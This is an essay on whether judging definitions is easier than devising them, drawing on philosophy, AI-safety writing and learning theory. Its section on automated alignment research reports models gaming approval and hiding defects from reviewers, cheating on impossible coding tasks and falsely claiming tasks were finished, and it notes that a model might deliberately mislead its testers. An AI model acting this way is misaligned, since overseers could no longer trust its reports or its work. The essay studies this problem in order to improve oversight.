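Earlier in the *Meno*, Socrates gives three sample definitions, two of shape and one of colour. One defines shape as the limit of a solid. When Meno then presses him for a definition of colour, Socrates answers in the style of Gorgias, a celebrated orator whom Meno admires. He says that colour is an outflow from shapes that fits our sight and that we can perceive. Meno thinks this is an excellent answer. Socrates replies that Meno likes it because he is used to that way of talking, and that the earlier answer about shape was better.

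Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favours the kind of answer that pleased Meno. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that errors in research done by AI will be harder to find than errors in human research. They give five reasons: the pressure this training creates to win approval, mistakes unlike those people make, correlated errors, the volume of work, and arguments that people can't follow.

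The pressure to win approval matters most for definitions. Suppose a model drafts 100 definitions, of which 20 are sound, 60 have a defect that the reviewer notices, and 20 have a defect that she misses. She rejects 60 of the 80 defective drafts, but half of the 40 she approves are defective. Now suppose the developer trains the model to write only drafts like the ones she approved, in the same proportions. Of the next 100 drafts, 50 will be sound and 50 will have defects she misses, and she will approve them all. The drafts are better on average, but her approval no longer distinguishes sound drafts from defective ones. Human authors also learn what reviewers like, and Bowkis and his colleagues claim only that training makes models do this to a greater extent.

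Unfamiliar mistakes are a smaller worry for a definition of a sentence or two, since the reviewer can read every word. The paper's example is an AI researcher that names a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Something similar could still happen when one model writes a definition and another applies it. Both might read a word such as "targets" in a way no human would, and the reviewer, reading it normally, would see nothing wrong.

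Correlated errors become a problem when a reviewer relies on several AI systems. The paper describes ten hypothetical studies that each suggest a new model is safe but all assume the same theory of how models behave, which may be wrong. Similarly, a company might have one model write a definition, a second propose test cases and a third look for counterexamples. If all three learned from similar data, they could all overlook the same kind of speech.

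The amount of material to review matters less, at least for a single definition. It would matter more if a model attached 500 worked examples, or if a company needed new definitions for dozens of policies every month and its reviewers began to skim.

Arguments that people can't follow are the least worrying of the five here. If people have to apply a definition, a reviewer can reject one they can't understand, because it has already failed. The exception is a definition that only machines will use. Bowkis and his colleagues expect AI systems to invent their own measures of whether a model is well behaved, and such a measure is in effect a definition. They warn that a flaw in one would spread to all the later research that tries to score well on it.

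The paper cites tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already produce work that only looks good. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. The figures show that the tendency was real, but they come from tasks where cheating could be detected, so they don't measure how many errors go unnoticed on tasks where it can't.

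The paper also offers grounds for a reply. It acknowledges that in most fields later work exposes earlier mistakes, and the main danger it describes is deploying a dangerous AI system before anyone notices the error. Most definitions are easier to take back than that. It also accepts that splitting a hard judgement into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and a reviewer can easily check a definition one clause or case at a time. She could also keep a second group of judges whose verdicts are never used in training. They would catch defects that the model had learned to hide from the first group specifically, but not defects that both groups would miss.

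### Wei Dai on judging philosophical work

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, doubts that people can tell when they have finished judging a philosophical proposal. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate. He compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise its answer. The computer counts as having solved a problem if its answer eventually stops changing and is correct, even if it never indicates that it has finished.

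Such a machine could solve the halting problem. It would start by writing "runs for ever", then run the program, and change the answer to "halts" if the program ever stopped. Its final answer would always be correct. But someone who looked at the screen after a year and read "runs for ever" wouldn't know whether that was the final answer. Similarly, when a definition has survived every objection so far, we don't know whether it will survive later ones, unless there is some argument that no further objection could succeed.

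Dai also doubts that judging is a separate skill that can be taught to a machine in isolation. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state of mind that changes how one does both. He sees the appeal of training an AI system on evaluation alone and then searching for whatever it scores highest. He thinks this might work, but that nobody understands philosophy well enough to be confident that it would. His doubt has some force in the case of definitions. Someone who has just heard about Socrates' madman will judge the next definition of justice differently, so an AI system trained to copy her earlier judgements would be out of date.

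In more recent comments, Dai points out that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem often reach very different conclusions. At least some of them must be judging badly, and it isn't obvious which. He worries that AI systems could slow philosophy down if their ability to produce plausible arguments improves faster than their ability to make real progress. In the discussion of his post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he added that hardly anyone yet trusted AI systems to do philosophy because they were so obviously bad at it, but that if the systems seemed to improve much more than they really had, many people would start to trust them and could be hard to dissuade.

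A commenter there raised a problem for any plan that relies on expert judges. A philosopher trained in the tradition of Derrida and one trained in the analytic tradition would each dismiss the other's account of truth as bad philosophy, and neither would accept the standards the other used to defend it. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* proposes that philosophers evaluate AI systems for philosophical competence, to create systems that are better at philosophy than people. The result might depend a good deal on which philosophers evaluated the systems.

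Dai is pessimistic partly because he believes that philosophy works differently from science and that we understand how science works much better. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, who denies that philosophy is exceptional in this way. If he is right, whatever makes AI systems good at science, and lets people judge their science, should help with philosophy too. The post tentatively favors Dai's view.

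Irving, one of the four authors from the AI Security Institute, has given a more practical answer. In a 2025 exchange, Dai argued that formal solutions to philosophical problems have a poor record. One of his examples was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical definition of ideal prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. He said it looked good at first but proved flawed on closer examination. Irving replied that Newton's physics is also wrong but still works across a large range of questions. Dai objected that people can see that philosophical formalisations fail on some questions, but can't say exactly where they are right. Irving answered that people do at least know where they have tested a theory, as physicists know the energies and sizes at which they have tested Newton's. An AI system could then warn its users when a question falls outside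 the tested range, even if they had no better theory.

Under Irving's suggestion, someone reviewing a definition of hate speech would have less to do. She could approve it for the kinds of post she had tested it on, and require a person to decide the rest. She would then need a way to tell which kind a new post belonged to. That is easy if the kinds are languages or countries, and much harder if they depend on whether the writer is joking.

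## The view that it depends on what evidence is available

Irving's answer to Dai works for physics because physicists have tested Newton's theory and know where it held. Philosophers can seldom test their theories this way. Carlsmith makes this difference central to his position in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025). He argues that some research is much easier to judge than other research, mainly because experiments or formal proof can help. He makes no general claim about whether judging is easier than producing.

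### Three kinds of research

Some research aims to improve a single number. For example, language model developers measure how well a model predicts internet text, and anyone can see whether a change improved the score.

Carlsmith calls a second kind "normal science". A biologist judging a colleague's work must answer vaguer questions, such as whether the experiment was worth doing and whether the explanation fits the other data. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering such questions, because they can run more experiments and check the mathematics. He also counts mathematics as normal science. Judging is harder where these aids are weaker. For instance, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions.

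In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a claim, and they don't see the answer afterwards. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates. He considers people's record in these areas fairly weak because they disagree so widely and for so long. He still sees reason for pessimism even though philosophers often agree on which work is good while disagreeing about its conclusions. A panel might likewise agree that a definition is careful and ingenious without agreeing that anyone should adopt it.

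Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if no test is available by the time someone has to judge it. Such research needn't involve more abstract thinking than other research. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Some questions become testable over time. Researchers could once only argue about whether AI systems would deceive their developers, but they can now run experiments on parts of that question. By Carlsmith's standard, a reviewer who must approve a definition of hate speech this week is judging conceptual work, even if a year of use would show how good the definition is.

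Wentworth offered his neurotransmitter example as an objection to this classification, since it shows that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement too. Carlsmith agreed that scientists need this kind of thinking, but replied that he classifies research by the tools available for judging it, and that a laboratory could probably test Wentworth's explanation. Wentworth accepted the classification but still worried about ideas that nobody suggests. Another commenter thought that the three kinds were a distraction, and that all that matters is how easily people can verify progress. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but wanted to explain what makes verification easy.

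The objection doesn't refute Carlsmith's classification, but Wentworth's point is important for definitions because a test of one definition usually relies on another. Suppose a company pays people to label 10,000 posts as hateful or not, and scores each proposed definition by how many of the labels it reproduces. Judging a definition then only requires reading its score. But the labellers relied on their own understanding of hate speech, and a definition that scores 98% may reproduce their mistakes. The company still has to decide whether the labels are right, which is the conceptual question it started with.

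### Judging a definition by where it came from

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could try to follow the physics, or you could look into the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that this suspect could invent it. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if it came from a much better liar.

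Occasionally the source of a claim hardly matters, because anyone can check it. If someone tells you that 8,633 is 89 × 97, you can multiply the numbers yourself, and you can likewise check the proof for the set-theoretic definition of an ordered pair. But suppose a reviewer spends an hour looking for counterexamples to a definition of hate speech and finds none. That is fairly good evidence for the definition if its author was a colleague trying to write a sound one, but weaker evidence if its author was a model whose training rewarded it for definitions that survive an hour's review. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes the general point that people often have good evidence that a colleague is doing their best, and may find it harder to get such evidence about an AI system.

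Polemarchus judged the source when he trusted Simonides, but a poet's reputation was a poor guide. A record of past performance would be better. Carlsmith suggests training an AI system on easy physics problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and using the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. A reviewer could similarly test a model on dictionary definitions, which she can check against usage, and mathematical ones, which she can check by proof. Carlsmith warns that the method fails if the AI system is deliberately misleading its testers.

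Even with an honest model, the method is less convincing for contested concepts. Defining hate speech for a policy differs in kind from writing a dictionary entry, because it requires deciding which uses of the term the policy needs. A model might be poor at making that decision even if it is excellent at reporting how people use the term.

### When each of Carnap's requirements can be checked

Carlsmith gives making concepts more formal as an example of conceptual research, so he would presumably expect many explications to be hard to judge. But a definition can be good or bad in several ways, and people can check some of these much sooner than others. The table applies his approach to Carnap's four requirements.

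| Requirement | Available check | Who can do it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Look for unclear or ambiguous terms; have several people apply the definition to the same cases | A careful reader; a few trial users | On reading, or within days |
| Simplicity | Look at the length and structure of the rules | A careful reader | On reading, except for the simplicity of the laws that use the concept |
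| Similarity | Compare the old and new concepts in the uses that matter | Someone who knows the old concept and the purpose of the new one | One case at a time, with no fixed end |
| Fruitfulness | See what people can prove, explain or predict with the concept | Specialists in the field | After use, sometimes generations later |

A reader can often tell which of two definitions is more exact just by reading them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap sympathised with a proposal by Arne Naess. Roughly, Naess called one expression more precise than another if it allows some but not all of the other's interpretations, and no new ones. For example, "an attack on a religion" could mean an attack on its followers or on its doctrines. "An attack on a religion's followers" allows only the first, so it is more precise. If each of two definitions allows an interpretation that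 the other excludes, neither is more precise in this sense.

A more exact definition isn't always a better one. Brun argues that a good explication need not be more exact than the concept it replaces, as long as it is no vaguer. Biologists' concept of fish might be just as vague as the everyday one and still be an improvement, because biologists can make more true generalizations about what it covers.

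Similarity takes longer to judge because no general rule sets how similar the two concepts must be. In biology, "berry" excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. Brun points out that this definition would be absurd in a kitchen, though it may suit biologists well. Once a judge knows what the new concept is for, she can compare cases without special skill, even if she couldn't have written the definition, but she can compare only the cases she has thought of.

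Fruitfulness is the hardest of the four to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap didn't explain how to count the general statements that make a concept fruitful. Trivial changes can turn one statement into endlessly many, so someone has to decide which ones matter. For example, if all fish have gills, then all fish in Norway have gills, and so do all fish in Sweden. Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* suggests that a mathematical result matters if, among other things, it helps explain why something is true. Judging that takes an expert, and the results may not exist until long after the definition is proposed.

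For a company's definition of hate speech, the nearest equivalent of fruitfulness is probably that moderators can use it to reach decisions the company is willing to defend. A trial could begin to show within weeks whether they can, while the fruitfulness of a mathematical definition can take much longer to judge.

### Two definitions of "prime"

Tappenden's clearest example is the prime numbers. At school, people learn that a whole number above 1 is prime if it is divisible only by 1 and itself. Under another definition, it is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. The number 7 meets both definitions, while 6 meets neither, because it is divisible by 2 and it divides 4 × 9 = 36 without dividing 4 or 9.

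The two definitions agree for all whole numbers above 1. Suppose first that p passes the second test, and write p as a product b × c. Then p must divide b or c. Say p divides b. Since b can't be larger than p, b equals p and c equals 1. So p is divisible only by 1 and itself.

Now suppose that p is divisible only by 1 and itself, and that it divides b × c but doesn't divide b. Then p and b have no common divisor except 1, so by a standard result there are whole numbers x and y, possibly negative, for which px + by = 1. Multiplying by c gives pcx + bcy = c. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides c, and so it passes the second test.

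A judge who compared the definitions on whole numbers would therefore find no difference, even if they checked every one. Carnap's tie-breaker, simplicity, would arguably have favoured the school definition, which doesn't mention products.

The definitions come apart in a larger system of numbers. Mathematicians had good reasons to look at such systems. Carl Friedrich Gauss, for example, extended the whole numbers to include the square root of −1 while trying to prove a law about fourth powers. The system that separates the two definitions consists of the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, including zero and negative ones. In this system 6 has two factorisations:

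6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

The second is correct because the middle terms cancel, leaving 1 − (−5) = 6.

In this system 2 fails the second test. It divides 6, but it doesn't divide 1 + √−5 or 1 − √−5, because halving either of them gives fractions. Yet it still passes the school test, if we ignore minus signs. Give each number a + b√−5 the size a² + 5b². When we multiply two numbers, their sizes multiply too. The size of 2 is 4, so if 2 were a product of two numbers other than ±1 and ±2, each of them would have size 2. But a² + 5b² is never 2, because it is at least 5 unless b is 0, and no whole number squared is 2.

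Number theorists chose to call numbers that pass the second test "prime" and those that pass the school test "irreducible". Tappenden explains that the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on the second property. One is that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, apart from the order of the factors. To prove this, suppose a number had two. Any prime in the first factorisation divides the product in the second, so it divides one of the primes there and must equal it. We can cancel the two and repeat until nothing is left. This argument fails at the first step for the two factorisations of 6 above, because 2 divides neither factor on the other side.

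Anyone who looked only at which ordinary numbers the definitions covered therefore lacked the evidence that settled the choice. Someone who studied the proof might have noticed that it uses the second property directly, which would have been a hint. But among ordinary numbers each property follows from the other, so there was little reason to call one of them the real definition.

The school definition works for ordinary numbers, and textbooks still use it. Gibbons, in *What is a prime, and who decides?*, compared two undergraduate algebra textbooks and found that one used the school definition and the other used the second definition. For the analogous concept for polynomials, each book switched to the other's approach. A third book gave the school definition and added that the other would also work.

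The example also doesn't show that judging a definition is harder than devising one. Someone who proposed the second definition while knowing only ordinary numbers could have predicted no better than a judge which definition would prove more useful. Once someone has described the larger system, a student can follow the check in a few minutes. This supports Carlsmith's view, since the skill needed to judge fell sharply once the evidence changed. But it took some of the best mathematicians in history to develop such systems and find out which facts about them mattered.

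### Definitions that look worse than they are

A definition that later turns out well can also look bad on a first reading. Tappenden's other main example is the Legendre symbol, which is used in number theory. For an odd prime p, the symbol (n/p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p, and −1 if none does. For example, squares that aren't multiples of 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so (2/7) is 1 and (3/7) is −1.

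The definition looks like three unrelated rules under one name. Its immediate use was to shorten a theorem called quadratic reciprocity. For two different odd primes p and q, the theorem relates the question whether p behaves like a square for q to the question whether q behaves like a square for p. Without the symbol, mathematicians have to state the theorem in separate cases. With it, they can write:

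(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

A slightly generalised version of the Legendre symbol also let the mathematician Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet reduce the eight cases in one of Gauss's proofs to two, which counts against the objection that the symbol only hides the cases. Much later, mathematicians found a far more general law, in which the symbol is a special case of a more general function. Tappenden says the whole development took nearly 200 years, counting from Leonhard Euler's early work. He concludes that the symbol marks a natural mathematical distinction, and that nobody could have established this from the form of its definition.

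Both of Tappenden's examples come from a field where people can prove what follows from a definition and largely agree on which results matter. Definitions of contested concepts can also give different results in new circumstances, but the new cases may not show which definition is better. Suppose a website's rules apply only to public posts. Under one definition, a post is public if anyone can read it. Under another, it is public if its author didn't choose the individual recipients. The two agree as long as the site offers only open posts and private messages. If it then adds closed groups with 50,000 members, they disagree about every post in those groups. Reviewers can use this case to rank the definitions only if they agree on whether the rules should apply to those groups.

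## What formal models say about checking and finding

If reviewers could look up the right verdict on any case, including posts in closed groups, we could count how many cases a person must look up to find the right definition and how many to check a definition that someone else proposes. Theoretical computer scientists have made such counts for concepts much simpler than hate speech or justice. The counts differ enormously between kinds of concepts, and they don't fully support either side of the dispute.

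### Claims about every case

Strictly, the class NP that Wentworth discussed consists of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution is such a question, because a completed grid proves that it does. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) note in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that people sometimes think a gap between finding and checking captures creativity, since finding a solution may require invention while checking a formal proof is rote work.

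But a question can belong to NP even if the answer "no" has no short proof. For example, one grid can prove that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, but not that it has none. Similarly, one case can prove that a definition has a counterexample, but no single case can prove that the definition fits every case. The comparison with NP therefore supports the view that refuting a definition is easy once someone supplies a counterexample, but not the view that certifying a definition is easy.

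Some universal claims have short proofs. The proof about ordered pairs covers infinitely many pairs in a few lines, because the same reasoning applies to all of them. If the cases share no structure, a judge has to check them one at a time.

### A million cases

Let the possible cases be the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, and let a concept be any set of these numbers. The only way to learn about the concept is to ask whether a particular number belongs to it. Theorists call the source of the answers an oracle, and here the oracle is always right.

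Suppose everyone knows that the concept is "all numbers from t upward", where t is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, but not what t is. Age limits work like this, since a rule that counts people as adults at 18 also counts them as adults at 40. To find t, we first ask whether 500,000 belongs. If it does, t is at most 500,000, and if it doesn't, t is larger. Either answer removes half the candidates, and we can keep halving those that remain. Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, which is more than a million, 20 questions are enough.

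Suppose someone proposes that t is 618,034. We can check this with at most two questions, by asking whether 618,034 and 618,033 belong. The proposal is right if the larger number belongs and the smaller one doesn't, and wrong otherwise. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses cut-offs of this kind to compare ways of learning. A learner's error shrinks roughly as 1/n after n random examples and as 1/2ⁿ after n well-chosen questions, while a teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples.

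The result is very different when everyone knows that the concept either is empty or contains exactly one number. If someone proposes that it is empty, confirming the proposal takes all 1,000,000 questions, because even after 999,999 answers of "no", the last number might still belong. If the proposal is false, one question about the right number refutes it, but someone who doesn't know which number that is will need about 500,000 questions on average.

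Certifying a definition is like this second example if the numbers stand for cases and the concept stands for the set of counterexamples. We certify the definition by confirming that this set is empty, and we refute it by giving one counterexample.

Common defects are much easier to find than rare ones. If 1% of the million cases are counterexamples, 300 random questions have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there is only one counterexample, the chance is 0.03%.

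### Find it, then compare

In both examples, checking a proposal never takes more questions than finding the answer takes in the worst case. This is true whenever there is exactly one right answer and the finder has to be certain of it, because a judge can find the answer herself and compare it with the proposal without asking any more questions.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, prove a version of this for software tools. An analyser finds a true statement about a program, while a verifier checks a statement that somebody proposes. We can turn any analyser into an equally powerful verifier by running it and checking whether its result implies the proposed statement. We can also turn any reasonable verifier into an equally powerful analyser if there are only finitely many possible statements, because a tool can check each one in turn. This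 can fail when there are infinitely many. For example, we can check that a program stops within n steps by running it for n steps, but a tool that always found the smallest such n, or reported that there was none, would solve the halting problem. The halting problem therefore makes finding harder than checking in this case, whereas Wentworth used it to show the opposite.

The comparison takes no effort in the million-case model because two sets of numbers are plainly the same or different, but with definitions it can be the hardest step. For example, even a logician who was sure of Turing's definition of computability needed Turing's proof that it was equivalent to Church's to confirm that Church's was also correct.

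The argument also fails when the producer may choose an easy instance. If a customer orders a cabinet with 1,000,000 empty drawers, the maker only has to leave them empty, but a customer who doesn't trust the maker has to open every drawer to check. Wentworth's example of a program that halts has this structure. Christiano's reply also applies, since a customer who can manage with ten drawers should order ten.

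Checking can also be harder than producing when the producer doesn't have to be certain. Take the concept that is either empty or a single number, and suppose that such concepts are empty 99 times out of 100. A producer who answers "empty" without asking any questions will be right 99% of the time, but confirming that answer still takes 1,000,000 questions.

The two camps often fail to address each other's claims because they compare different pairs of tasks. Christiano holds authors and judges to the same standard, and the argument above proves him right if both must be certain and there is one right answer. Wentworth is right when the comparison is between an author who can choose an easy instance, or doesn't have to be certain, and a judge who must be certain about any instance they are given.

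Wentworth's pair is closer to the position of someone who has to approve a definition. Lowering the judge's standard to the author's makes their tasks equally easy. A judge who also says "empty" without asking anything will be right 99% of the time, but her approval will add nothing to the author's word.

### Definitions as lists of conditions

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study how many examples a helpful teacher needs. The teacher and the learner both know a list of candidate concepts, and the teacher shows the learner cases, each labelled as belonging or not, until only the right concept fits. The teaching dimension is the fewest examples that are enough to teach the hardest concept on the list. It is also the number of questions needed to confirm a correct proposal in the worst case, since a judge can ask about the same cases. They note that finding a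 concept by asking questions can't take fewer than this number, because a teacher could use the same questions and their answers as examples.

The teaching dimension is 2 for "all numbers from t upward" and 1,000,000 for "empty or one number". The second value is the highest possible for a class of 1,000,001 candidates. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class reaches this maximum, removing one candidate, here the empty concept, lowers the teaching dimension to 1. A judge who knows that the concept contains exactly one number can confirm any correct proposal with one question, although finding the number may take 999,999 questions.

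Another of their results comes closer to ordinary definitions. Each case has or lacks each of 20 features, and it falls under the concept if it has all the required ones. Finding the required features takes 20 questions, each about a case that lacks just one feature. If someone proposes three particular features as the required ones, four questions are enough to check the proposal. A case with only those three features should fall under the concept, and it should no longer do so if we remove any one of them.

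They also consider rectangles on a grid, such as a definition that combines a range of ages with a range of incomes. To check one, a judge asks about two opposite corners and the four neighbouring points just outside them, whatever the size of the grid.

| What everyone knows about the concept | Questions to find it, at worst | Questions to confirm a correct proposal |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers from t upward | 20 | 2 |
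| Exactly one number | 999,999 | 1 |
| Empty, or exactly one number | 1,000,000 | 1 for a number, 1,000,000 for "empty" |
| A list of required features, out of 20 | 20 | 4 if three are required |
| A rectangle on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid | About 1,000,000 | At most 6 |

The small numbers in the last column depend on what everyone knows beforehand. Many definitions offer alternatives. For example, a post might count as hate speech if it meets all the conditions on one list or all those on another. Goldman and Kearns show that ℓ + k examples are enough for k lists with ℓ conditions in total, so three lists with ten conditions would take 13. But the learner has to know k beforehand, because these examples don't rule out a further list. A definition that omits a whole way in which posts can be hateful might therefore fit all 13 examples.

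Short definitions can also be extremely hard to check. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) studied concepts that a fairly short formula can express using only "and" and "or". He showed that the number of examples needed to teach them can grow exponentially, which answered a question Goldman and Kearns had left open. A reviewer could read such a definition quickly and still be unable to certify it by testing cases.

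### Checking what a machine has learned

In these models the judge chooses which cases to ask about. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) instead considers a judge who receives random examples with correct labels. Someone she doesn't trust offers her a rule for predicting the labels. She wants to check whether the rule is good using fewer examples than she would need to learn one herself.

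Checking a proposed rule is easy if a perfect rule exists. The checker tries the proposed rule on a few hundred examples and rejects it if it makes too many mistakes. The number of examples she needs depends on how accurate she wants the rule to be, not on how many rules the author had to choose from. The number needed to learn a rule grows with d, a measure of how varied the candidate rules are, so the gap between the two numbers can be arbitrarily large.

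When no rule is perfect, it is harder for her to judge a proposed one. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time may be the best available or a very poor one. To tell which, she has to know how well the best candidate does. To show that a rule is near the best, she has to establish another universal claim, that no candidate does much better.

Goldwasser and colleagues found that such a claim can have a short proof. Suppose each candidate rule predicts that students will pass an exam if they studied for at least a certain number of hours. The author points out that 15% of all students studied for less than five hours and passed, while another 15% studied for more than five hours and failed. A rule with a cut-off at or below five hours is wrong about everyone in the second group, and a rule with a higher cut-off is wrong about everyone in the first. So every cut-off is wrong about at least 15% of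 students, and the judge only has to check two percentages to confirm this.

They showed that, for rules combining d such cut-offs, the number of examples a judge needs grows roughly as √d, while the number needed for learning grows roughly as d. If d is 10,000, that is something like 100 examples instead of 10,000. The judge can be sure only that the approved rule has at most about twice the error of the best one. Mutreja and Shafer removed this factor of two for a closely related kind of rule. They also proved that, if nobody can assume a nearly perfect rule exists, the number of examples a judge needs always grows at least as fast as √d. The saving is often smaller. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, give a method for checking rules made up of k separate rectangles using a number of examples that grows roughly as k^(6/7). Goldwasser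 and colleagues constructed a set of rules for which checking takes about as many examples as learning.

A judge can sometimes also save work by using evidence that is easier to get. In one of their methods, learning requires answers about specially chosen cases, and only the author can get those answers. The judge asks the author for them but mixes in cases whose answers she already knows. The author can't tell which cases these are, so lying is risky. Planting defects to test a critic relies on much the same idea.

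An untrusted helper is much more useful for showing that something is wrong than for ruling out problems. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, study a judge who draws samples from data with k possible values. Even with the helper, she needs about √k samples to confirm that all k values are equally common, or roughly 1,000 for a million values. To confirm with the helper that the values are far from equally common, she needs only a fixed number of samples, however large k is.

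If all values are equally common, the judge can work out in advance everything an honest helper would say, so the helper can't save her any samples. This explains the difference, and similar reasoning applies to clean reports about definitions. A reviewer could have written "I found no counterexamples" herself, so the value of such a report depends on how good the critic is.

The difficulty of judging also depends on whether the judge sees incorrect examples. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a judge who sees correct statements one after another and has to decide whether a language model ever produces incorrect ones. Suppose that either all whole numbers are correct or all but one are. An author who never repeats a number will make at most one mistake. But a judge who sees only correct numbers can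 never tell whether a missing number is wrong or hasn't come up yet. They prove that detecting errors from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying the whole set of correct statements, which is usually impossible.

If the judge also sees incorrect statements labelled as incorrect, she can always reach the right verdict eventually, but she may never know that she has, like Dai's imaginary computer that can still change its answer. For definitions, this means that someone who sees only clear examples of hate speech can't find out whether a definition is too broad.

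Ranking can take the judge far less work than any of this. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) give the judge two competing helpers, at least one of whom is honest, and ask her to choose the more accurate of two models. The helpers report the correct answers for a set of cases. If they disagree, the judge looks up one disputed answer and from then on believes whichever helper was right. More elaborate versions let her choose a model almost as accurate as the better one after looking up a single answer. With only one helper, she would have to look up almost all the answers. The helpers may have to do an enormous amount of work.

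### Where the answers come from

Canetti and colleagues have in mind models that predict how proteins interact, where a judge can settle a disputed answer with an expensive laboratory experiment. No experiment can settle whether a comedian's joke is hate speech, so the reviewer has to decide for herself or ask other people, who often disagree. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that some real statements aren't clearly correct or incorrect. They argue that this strengthens their negative result, since detecting errors must be even harder in practice. The same reasoning weakens their positive result, because it requires someone to label the incorrect statements.

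The definition of "planet", for example, has three conditions, so if the right definition is a single list of required features, four cases are enough to verify it. One of them must be a body that meets the first two conditions but not the third. Pluto is such a body, but astronomers had no independent answer to whether it should count as a planet, because that was part of what the definition had to settle.

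Occasional wrong answers can make a check unreliable when it requires many questions. If the oracle is wrong once in every 1,000 answers, both answers needed to check a cut-off will be right 99.8% of the time. But a judge who asks about all 1,000,000 numbers to confirm that a concept is empty will get about 1,000 false counterexamples, and won't be able to tell a real one from them. Asking again helps only if the oracle doesn't keep making the same mistakes.

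The models also start with a complete list of possible cases. Nobody can list every post that people might write, and a reviewer can't ask about a case she hasn't thought of. Most of these counts also leave out the time a judge spends choosing which questions to ask.

Almost all these models judge a proposal only by the cases it covers. The two definitions of "prime" cover the same whole numbers, so even a perfect oracle for whole numbers could not have settled the choice between them.

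## Whether people recognise a flaw once it is shown to them

A counterexample refutes a definition only if the judge recognises it as a counterexample. Formal models assume the judge will, because their oracle always gives the right answer. Christiano thinks correct objections are usually easy for people to confirm too. Two recent projects provide some evidence, because both asked people to judge objections that someone else had thought of.

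### Counterexamples to everyday definitions

Drucker and Mahowald's *The Counterexample Game* covers 20 concepts, including friend, expert, lying, consent and game. One copy of a language model gives counterexamples to a definition, another revises the definition to deal with them, and the process repeats.

Suppose someone first defines a game as "an activity with rules that people do for fun". A critic describes a professional poker player who finds poker tedious and plays only to pay her rent. She is still playing a game, so the definition looks too narrow. A defender could reply that people in general play poker for fun, even if she doesn't. This defence depends on reading the definition as being about kinds of activity rather than each occasion of play, and the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

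Suppose the second model then changes the definition to "an activity with rules and a way of winning". The next critic describes two children pretending to be pirates, with no fixed rules and no winner. The definition clearly excludes this case, but it isn't clear that this is a mistake. People talk about games of make-believe, but a judge might consider that a looser use of the word that the definition needn't cover. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no feature is common to everything we call a game, though Bernard Suits later defended a definition.

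Two judges can therefore disagree about a counterexample because they read the definition differently or classify the case differently. To see how often they disagree, Drucker and Mahowald had five trained raters judge 60 model-written counterexamples. The raters accepted 32% of them, while Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, accepted 60%.

Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. If each rater accepted 32% of the counterexamples, two raters would agree on 56% of them by chance, so these kappas correspond to actual agreement of about 61% to 73%. When two raters disagree, at least one is wrong, unless the word is so vague that there is no right verdict. If two raters disagree on 39% of the counterexamples, their error rates must therefore average at least about 20%.

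Kappa between the model and the raters' consensus was 0.42, higher than between any two people. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the raters, because a consensus evens out individual lapses and so is easier to agree with than one person is.

The figures also suggest that the model errs mainly by accepting counterexamples that people reject. If the consensus also accepted 32% of the counterexamples, then out of every 100, the model and the raters both accepted about 30 and both rejected about 38. The model alone accepted about 30 more, and the raters alone accepted only about two. On that assumption, the model accepted nearly every counterexample that the raters accepted, but the raters rejected about half of the ones it accepted.

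Christiano's claim is about correct objections. Reviewers also receive incorrect ones, and the raters in this experiment judged most of the objections incorrect. Reviewers therefore have to be good at rejecting incorrect objections as well as accepting correct ones.

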